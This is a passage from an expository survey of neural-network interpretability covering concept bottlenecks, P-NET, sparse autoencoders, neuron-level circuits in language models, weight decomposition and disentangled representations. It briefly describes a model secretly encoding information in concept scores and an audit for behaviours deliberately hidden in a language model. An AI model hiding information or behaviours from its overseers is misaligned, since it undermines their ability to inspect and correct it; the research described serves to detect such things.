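The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second component. In the basketball example, 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1, and the team's name is lost. Rounding usually lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, which is often why leakage helped the model. Even with rounding, a model can give false values for a concept unrelated to the answer and use them as a code. To detect this, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* ranks the concepts by how closely their true values are related to the answer, then checks whether the predicted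 values of the least relevant ones are more useful than the true values.

Leakage would be even more likely in a language model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. Choosing the next word takes far more information than a list such as "legal", "polite" and "about medicine" contains, so training would reward concept scores that also encode particular words. Designers could add unnamed units beside the concepts to carry the remaining information. This would make leakage less likely, but the concepts would then explain only part of each prediction.

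### Nodes named after genes and pathways

Biologists have also tried to name the nodes inside a network. In a biology-informed network, each hidden node stands for a gene or a pathway, which is a group of genes that work together, and nodes connect only where biologists know of a relationship. P-NET, a well-known example, has 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways arranged in six layers. Researchers trained it on genetic data from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the cancer had spread. After training, software calculates an importance score for each node, and researchers take the highest-scoring nodes to be the genes and pathways that matter.

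Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, tested whether those lists stay the same after retraining. They trained P-NET 50 more times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many importance scores were also similar, but a substantial number were not, and in each of the last two layers the original's most important node ranked second in the new networks. DTox, another model of this type, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so in the worst case one run's ranking was almost the reverse of another's.

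Stable scores can also be misleading. When Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the patients' outcomes, P-NET could no longer predict anything, but its importance scores were still consistent between runs and correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the real outcomes. This is probably because some nodes receive information from many more genes than others, which gives them high scores whatever the data contain. Refitting, one of the tests of a match, would not detect this error because the wiring is the same every time.

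They therefore recommend averaging over many runs and subtracting the scores from networks trained on shuffled outcomes. After this correction, the gene for the androgen receptor, whose role in prostate cancer is well documented, kept a high score. The score of TP53, a gene involved in many processes, fell below what the wiring alone would produce. The correction also made the results more specific to each disease. Correlations between the scores for four types of cancer fell from a range of 0.55 to 0.83 to a range of −0.02 to 0.47. Of 25 biology-informed models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly and only one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

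*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* favours building biological knowledge into a network's connections, but warns that researchers often present the rediscovery of known relationships as evidence that a model is biologically plausible. That objection partly applies to the androgen receptor result. The comparison between cancers is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer in advance.

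A node's importance to a prediction doesn't show that it represents what it is named after. P-NET's gene nodes are tied fairly securely to their names, because each receives only three measurements, all of them about that gene. A pathway node combines many genes, using weights trained to predict the spread of cancer. It may be important in every run even if its activation doesn't track how active the pathway is in a patient's cells. To check whether it does, researchers would have to measure the pathway's activity separately and compare it with the node's value.

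## How much can be read from a trained network

P-NET's designers decided what each node would stand for before they trained it. Most networks are trained without such a plan, and researchers try to work out afterwards what their parts do, which is called mechanistic interpretability. This work matters for the second claim by Baudart and colleagues, that probabilistic programming leaves a deep network's parameters as opaque as before, because they assume the parameters are opaque to begin with.

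Reading a network can mean reading a weight, a neuron or a computation. In the digit classifier, reading the weight between the 400th pixel and the 17th hidden neuron would mean knowing what a value of 0.3 stands for. Reading the neuron means knowing what makes it active, perhaps a closed loop near the top of the image. Reading the computation means knowing how that neuron and the others produce the answer 9 instead of 4.

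Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The layers in between, called MLPs, resemble the digit classifier's hidden layer. Each neuron $j$ takes a weighted sum of the stream and turns it into an activation $a_j$. It then adds a fixed list of outgoing weights $w_j$ to the stream, multiplied by that activation, so the whole layer adds

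$$\sum_j a_j w_j.$$

The incoming weights determine when a neuron is active, and the outgoing weights determine what it contributes.

### More concepts than neurons

Until recently, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong place to look for concepts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

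The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each concept activates two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts. If cats activate neurons 1 and 2, cars activate 1 and 3, and Korean text activates 1 and 4, neuron 1 will activate for three unrelated concepts. Later layers can still separate the concepts because each has its own pair. But this works only if few concepts occur together. When all four neurons are active, any of three different pairs of concepts could have activated them.

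If networks work this way, researchers have to undo the mixing before they can read anything. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of many features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$, a combination of neurons, and a value $f_i$ that is never negative. Because there are more features than neurons, many weighted sums of the directions could give the same activations. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the $f_i$, which leaves most of them at zero for any token. In the four-neuron example, the autoencoder should learn six features and reconstruct each token's activations from one or two of them.

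The small model had a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of its activations, and concentrated on a set of 4,096 features. They argued that a typical feature was much easier to interpret than a typical neuron, but left open whether the model was really made of these features or whether they were only a convenient description.

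They also found that superposition can't be the whole explanation. When they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four situations are equally common, each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens and its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two situations.

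*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists ways other than superposition that a neuron can come to respond to several concepts. The simplest is a rotation, like the one that turned verbal and numerical ability into general ability and a leaning toward one or the other. Two neurons can represent one concept by their sum and another by their difference. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

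### Recognisable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool, and researchers usually judged them by whether people or language models could describe what each feature responded to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this criterion in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, then used software to describe the features and score the descriptions. The descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones.

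A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from one word to the next. An autoencoder can pick out these differences and produce a feature that responds to, say, the word "river". The description "responds to river" is correct, but it describes only the input text, not what the network does with it.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with very flexible maps, which could locate an algorithm in untrained models. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, and researchers can also test this by changing a feature and checking what happens. A recognisable feature needs evidence from such a test before it counts as part of an explanation.

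### Circuits made of neurons

Sparse autoencoders have other drawbacks. They require separate training, and their reconstructions are imperfect, which leaves part of the original computation in an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* how much an autoencoder improves on the model's own neurons.

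They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and a simple grammatical task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it has to ignore the nearer noun and choose the singular. The researchers looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that is responsible for this preference. They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence, let the top few vary normally and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

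$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. For example, if the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything fixed and 3.9 with only the circuit active, the faithfulness is $3.4/3.5$, or 97%. The researchers also did the reverse and fixed only the circuit, which should make the preference disappear.

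About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits made of neurons did about as well as circuits of the same size made of features from sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had trained on the same model. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have already been added together. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP's outputs. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoders.

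The second experiment came closer to reading a computation. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the version of Llama trained for conversation, the method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which software had written earlier, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not alter the top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

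This is good evidence, because the researchers intervened on the neurons and tested specific predictions. But it covers 23 of the 257 neurons, selected by people who knew from earlier work which groups to expect. To describe a circuit, a person also needs to know how the neurons affect one another. Starting from 1,000 neurons for the grammatical task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

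### One neuron, one job?

The wider dispute began in October 2026 with a long essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped introduce the idea of polysemantic neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its own best examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share.

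Under superposition, a network packs concepts together wherever there is room, so which concepts share a neuron is arbitrary and uninformative. Cammarata thinks that neurons instead start by detecting one thing and extend to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

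Cammarata attributes the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 to flaws in the network's design. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had less specific neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car.

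The figure that attracted most attention concerns the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. Preliminary checks suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the median neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. As Cammarata explains at length, the new percentages depend on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and judges might disagree about whether these form a single theme. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

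People can find a theme after the fact in almost any collection of texts, so a description is more convincing if it predicts something new. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay, tests whether descriptions can do this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

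Their first test measured how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 13.5%, a rise of that size lowers it to 12.8%.

They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computations they took part in. Most neurons had either a single group or one far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, is used mainly for Colorado but in rare cases for tornadoes.

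Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since almost any rough description would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, a neuron was removed and its strong activations were replaced with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results make it unlikely that the descriptions are only themes found after the fact, although they mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

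### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. Their post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, was one of two on this question that Anthropic published in November. One neuron in the conversational version of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An older automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

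In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. The interpretations were tested by switching neurons off or moving their contributions to other layers, and a contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. A fact can therefore depend on many neurons that a person can still interpret one by one.

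The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. It concerns what a neuron adds on one occasion, so a neuron that responds to ten unrelated kinds of text could still pass if it always adds the same thing.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with existing tools to test whether interpreting them is useful. Neurons chosen for what they respond to and contribute generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Such comparisons are a sensible way to test an interpretation, because a neuron with the wrong description would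 make a poor detector.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from praise as a major moment in the history of science to dismissal. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His figure is presumably a rough guess. The other reactions are judgments of how far the evidence goes and don't dispute particular results.

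In the most informative reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the forum user inneratom-ai (2026) noted that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues all came from one model. The user tested 23 open models, 17 of them ordinary "dense" models and six mixtures of experts, and measured how many neurons each had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
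|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect one-word label, reading the labels of the neurons needed for a single token would take more than three days at one label per second.

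The post also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one expert that handles every token. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although 12% would be enough if all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The post doesn't report this check for the Goodfire model and warns that the result may not apply to it.

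inneratom-ai is a pseudonym and this was the account's first post on the forum, but the measurements use a clear procedure that others can repeat on public models. They don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that are each perfectly clear. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure. What the counts do show is that readable neurons may still add up to an unreadable computation.

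They are also compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that 200 neurons were sufficient, because those neurons account only for the preference between two forms of a verb in sentences built from four templates, with everything else about the sentence taken as given. Keeping all of a model's predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged is a much larger task. There may therefore be a short explanation of why a model wrote "are", but not of everything the model did.

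In another forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to the choice of test data. The post argues that people want to interpret models mainly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so tests should include unusual text, such as gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It adds that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post has no measurements and does not show that the descriptions fail on such text.

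The objection is still reasonable, because the loss is an average. If the whole 2.9% rise fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those tokens would almost quadruple, and the average would be the same. Those rare tokens might be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that old designs produced messy layers. Both results may well be right for the networks they concern, in which case no general claim about whether neurons are readable would be true.

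### Reading the weights themselves

Most of this work is about activations. Reading the weights would be more ambitious. Weights have the same values for every input, so a person who understood all of them would have a description of the network that holds in every context, much like a program's source code. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard even when the parts the weights connect are easy to interpret.

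The parts communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are parts. Suppose a feature for Korean text writes to the stream in one direction, and a feature for web addresses reads from another direction at an angle of 60 degrees. The strength of the connection between them is the cosine of that angle, 0.5, so judging by the weights alone, Korean text strongly promotes web addresses. If the two never occur together, the connection has no effect on the model's behaviour, and it exists only because the stream has too few dimensions for every direction to be at right angles to all the others. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They studied these weights by training a one-layer model and scoring each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect was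 helpful. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, had found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

Superposition may therefore occur in the residual stream even if it is rare among neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this because compression is needed much more in the stream, and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The argument is mostly theoretical.

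Parameter decomposition tries to find the meaningful parts of the weights directly. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece responds to one pattern $v_c$ in its input and writes one pattern $u_c$ to its output. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 1.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

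The four numbers on the left mean little individually. On the right, the first piece responds to the sum of the two inputs and the second to their difference.

Algebra alone allows other decompositions. The same matrix is also the sum of a piece that passes on the first input, a piece that passes on the second, and a piece that adds their total to both outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues use data to choose between decompositions. They look for pieces of which only a few matter for any given input, and check this by randomly weakening the supposedly unimportant ones during training, which should leave the output unchanged. If the two inputs are always either equal or opposite, this method favors the first decomposition, because it needs only one piece at a time. Other data might favor a different one, so the objection about test data applies here too.

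Their experiments used small networks built for the purpose. Goodfire has since developed a method called VPD. Linsefors points out that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons, and counts this as evidence against superposition there. That inference depends on VPD having found all the pieces, including those that matter only for rare inputs.

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a language model's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed the parts that a particular task didn't need. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark of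 either kind and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention step then copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit is small enough that a person can follow every connection and say what each weight is for.

That is the strongest counterexample to the claim that parameters are opaque. However, for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights.

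### Whether a probabilistic program helps

Baudart and colleagues treated the opacity of deep networks as a settled fact, which it no longer is. Researchers can now describe many neurons well enough to predict and change what a model does, and can read some small circuits completely. But Baudart and colleagues' second claim, that a network's parameters are as opaque inside a probabilistic program as outside one, could be true at any level of opacity. To refute it, someone would have to show that a prior, a posterior or a probabilistic programming language made a network easier to read.

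The experiments on neurons by Arora, Cammarata, Tigges, Shone and their colleagues all used ordinary networks, which have one value for each weight. The same methods would work on a single set of weights drawn from a Bayesian network's posterior, but with 1,000 sets, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment with digits, there would be 1,000 networks to read.

Symmetries in the weights don't prevent such readings, as the neuron for "John" shows. Its position in the layer is arbitrary, but its outgoing weights lead to the model's list of tokens, where "John" has a fixed place. A person can read these weights by following them to that list, just as the inputs gave meaning to the paths in the sparse networks of Høyheim and colleagues. A posterior that covers all the equivalent networks treats every neuron in the layer alike, so a researcher would have to read the sampled networks one at a time or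 match up their neurons first.

Sparsity is the most plausible exception. A prior that sets weights to zero can make a network easier to follow, and a programmer can write such a prior in a probabilistic programming language. But Gao and colleagues got their readable circuits without a prior, by forcing weights to zero during ordinary training. The benefit comes from having few connections, whether or not a prior produces them.

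Sampling several networks could help check an interpretation. If a neuron for "John" appeared in 950 of 1,000 samples, a researcher could be more confident that the data favor having one. Training an ordinary network several times from different starting points would provide much the same check. Either way, someone would first have to work out what the neuron does.

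## Disentangled representations and why data alone cannot produce them

Baudart and colleagues saw hope in disentangled representations. If a network learned by itself to give each factor its own latent variable, people would only have to name the variables and would not need to interpret the network's neurons and weights.

### One variable for each factor

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, call a representation disentangled if each latent variable responds to one factor behind the data and hardly at all to the others. They tested for this on 737,280 generated pictures of hearts, ovals and squares, now known as dSprites. The pictures differ in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. In a disentangled representation, one variable might rise as the shape moves to the right and stay the same when the shape grows or turns.

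Disentanglement is different from statistical independence. Suppose the size and darkness of circles in a set of drawings are independent, and both have a standard normal distribution. Their sum and difference are then independent too. But people have no word for "size plus darkness", which gives a large pale circle the same score as a small dark one.

Height and weight are different concepts, but taller people tend to be heavier, so a model whose latent variables must be independent can't have one for each. If both have the same variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and the model may learn "overall size" and "slimness" instead. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives hair length and gender as another correlated pair.

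Sparsity is also different from disentanglement. A representation is sparse if most of its variables are zero for any one input, as the features of the sparse autoencoders in the previous section are. A disentangled representation of dSprites isn't sparse, because every picture has a position, a size and a rotation. A representation with one variable for small green apples, another for large red apples and so on would be very sparse, but each variable would mix size with colour.

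A variable can also be easy to interpret without being disentangled. Trained on photographs of celebrities, the model of Higgins and colleagues learned a variable that, when changed, gradually turned an elderly man into a younger woman. The change is easy to describe, but it combines age and gender. Conversely, a disentangled variable can be hard to interpret if it captures a single real factor that people have no name for.

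### A definition based on symmetry

Some factors don't fit into one variable. An angle goes round in a circle, so a single number representing it has to jump somewhere, such as from 359 degrees to 0. On dSprites, the model used two variables for rotation, which roughly tracked the sine and cosine of the angle.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, allow for this by starting from changes to the world. In their example, an object moves around a grid and changes colour in steps around a colour wheel. If it leaves the grid on one side, it comes back on the other. These changes form a group, which means that any two of them in succession make another change in the group and that each can be undone. The group splits into horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes:

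$$G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c.$$

Let $f(w)$ be the representation of a state of the world $w$. The definition requires every change $g$ in the group to have a counterpart that acts on the representation, so that

$$g \cdot f(w) = f(g \cdot w).$$

Moving the object and then encoding the picture must give the same result as encoding the original picture and then applying the corresponding change to the representation. The representation must also split into parts, each responding to only one of the three kinds of change. A part may contain several variables, so a sine and a cosine together can represent an angle.

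Under this definition, some separations are impossible. Turning a die 90 degrees around one axis and then around another puts a different face on top than making the same turns in the opposite order. Because the order matters, no representation can give each of the three axes of rotation its own part.

However, whether a representation counts as disentangled depends on how one splits the group. Suppose the grid has as many columns as colours. A step to the right, and a step to the right combined with a step around the colour wheel, can together produce every combination of column and colour. The variables "colour" and "column minus colour" are disentangled with respect to these two changes. Higgins and colleagues accept that mathematics can't identify the natural split, and their definition assumes that someone has already chosen it. They suggest that a system could discover it by acting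 on the world and seeing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) takes the stronger position that such interaction is necessary.

### A heavier penalty on information

Most methods for learning disentangled variables build on the β-VAE from the 2017 paper. It takes the evidence lower bound of an ordinary VAE and multiplies the penalty by a number $\beta$:

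$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary VAE. With $\beta = 4$, the penalty for the encoder's precision in the earlier example would rise from 3.8 to 15.2.

Averaged over all images, the KL term has three parts:

$$\underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)}_{\text{total correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{shape of each variable}}.$$

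Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of the latent variables over the whole data set. The information term measures how much the latent variables reveal about individual images. Total correlation is zero when the variables are independent, and the last term compares each variable's distribution with the prior. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty on all three terms. Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra penalty only on total correlation, because penalizing the information term also makes the reconstructions worse.

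Independence can't explain why the variables would line up with size and darkness, because their sum and difference are just as independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the encoder causes the alignment. The encoder returns a separate standard deviation for each latent variable, so its estimates can be precise for one and vague for another, but it can't represent correlated errors.

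Suppose, for example, that pictures vary in a shape's position and size, each with a standard normal distribution, and that an error in position spoils more pixels than an error in size. An error of $e$ lowers the reconstruction term by $99e^2/2$ for position but only $3e^2/2$ for size. With one latent variable for each factor and $\beta = 1$, the best standard deviations for the latent variables are 0.1 for position and 0.5 for size. The total loss is then 3.00, counting the drop in the reconstruction term and the part of the penalty that depends on the standard deviations.

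Rotating the two latent variables by 45 degrees makes each an equal mixture of position and size. Both mixtures affect the pixels equally, so the encoder's best choice is a standard deviation of 0.14 for each. This gives size more precision than it needs and position less, and the loss rises to 3.95. If $\beta$ increases to 4 and the encoder's means stay the same, the advantage of the unmixed variables grows from 0.96 to 2.87. But if position and size had equal effects on the pixels, the two arrangements would have the same loss and training would not favor either.

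Burgess and colleagues also checked which factors a model represents first when information is scarce. They gave a model the true factors of dSprites and slowly raised the amount of information it could use. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model reproduced only the position correctly in its pictures. It also reproduced the size by 7.3 nats, the shape by 15.4 and the rotation by 23.8.

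Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) supported the explanation mathematically in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. They showed that separate standard deviations, together with the encoder's noise, push the decoder towards making small changes to different latent variables alter the picture in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, has the same property. The effect is an "accident" because researchers usually choose separate standard deviations to save computation.

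The heavier penalty makes reconstructions worse. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the best achievable value of the objective never rises as $\beta$ increases, because the KL term is never negative. The pictures become blurrier, and factors that affect few pixels may disappear. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some models trained with $\beta = 4$ ignored the rotation of a cube and drew a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. An explanation based on such a model's variables could not mention rotation. If $\beta$ is too large, the variables also become mixed again, because the model has to fit several factors into little remaining capacity.

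Burgess and colleagues reduced this drawback by giving the model a target for the KL term and raising that target from 0 to 25 nats during training. On a coloured version of dSprites, this produced well-separated factors and sharp pictures.

### Measuring disentanglement

Higgins and colleagues also introduced a way to score a model in their 2017 paper. It requires data whose true factors are known:

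1. Choose a factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate a pair of pictures with the same size but random values for everything else.
3. Encode both pictures and record how far apart they are on each latent variable.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and average the differences.
5. Train a simple linear classifier to tell from these averages which factor was the same within each pair. Its accuracy is the score.

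If one latent variable tracks size, its average difference will be close to zero whenever size is the fixed factor, so the classifier can easily identify that factor. On dSprites, the β-VAE with $\beta = 4$ scored 99.2%, an ordinary VAE 61.6% and PCA 84.9%.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the variables are disentangled. Take the circles with size $s$ and darkness $d$, and rotate the variables by 30 degrees:

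$$u = 0.87s + 0.5d, \qquad v = -0.5s + 0.87d.$$

When two circles have the same size, they differ only in darkness, and the difference in $u$ is always 58% of the difference in $v$. When they have the same darkness, the difference in $v$ is smaller. A classifier that uses the smaller difference always correctly identifies which property the circles share, even though both variables mix size with darkness.

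The mutual information gap (MIG) is harder to satisfy. For each factor, it finds the two latent variables that reveal most about it and subtracts the runner-up's information from the leader's:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I_{\text{best}}(k) - I_{\text{next}}(k)}{H(k)}.$$

$K$ is the number of factors, and the entropy $H(k)$ is the information needed to specify factor $k$ completely. In the example, $u$ carries 0.69 nats about size and $v$ carries 0.14. If we sort the sizes into 20 equally common classes, the entropy is 3.0 nats and the MIG is about 0.18, whereas fully separate variables would score 1. However, the MIG penalises a model that represents an angle by its sine and cosine, even though the symmetry definition allows this.

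Different metrics can also rank the same methods differently. Simon and colleagues trained several methods on 3DShapes, a set of generated pictures of coloured objects in a room, and averaged the scores over ten runs. DCI, one of the metrics in the table, is based on how useful each latent variable is for predicting each factor.

| Metric | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-factor classifier (2017) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
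| FactorVAE's own metric | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| MIG | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| DCI | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

FactorVAE ranks last on the first two metrics, including the one its inventors designed, and first on the other two. These rankings are uncertain because the scores varied so much between runs, but scores are clearly higher on some metrics than on others, and the top row alone would make the problem look almost solved.

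### Identical pictures from mixed variables

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee disentangled variables from unlabelled data alone. The simplest case is the rotation problem from factor analysis, applied to a network.

Let $z_1$ be a circle's size and $z_2$ its darkness, independent and standard normal, and let the decoder $g$ turn them into a picture. Rotating by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

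$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

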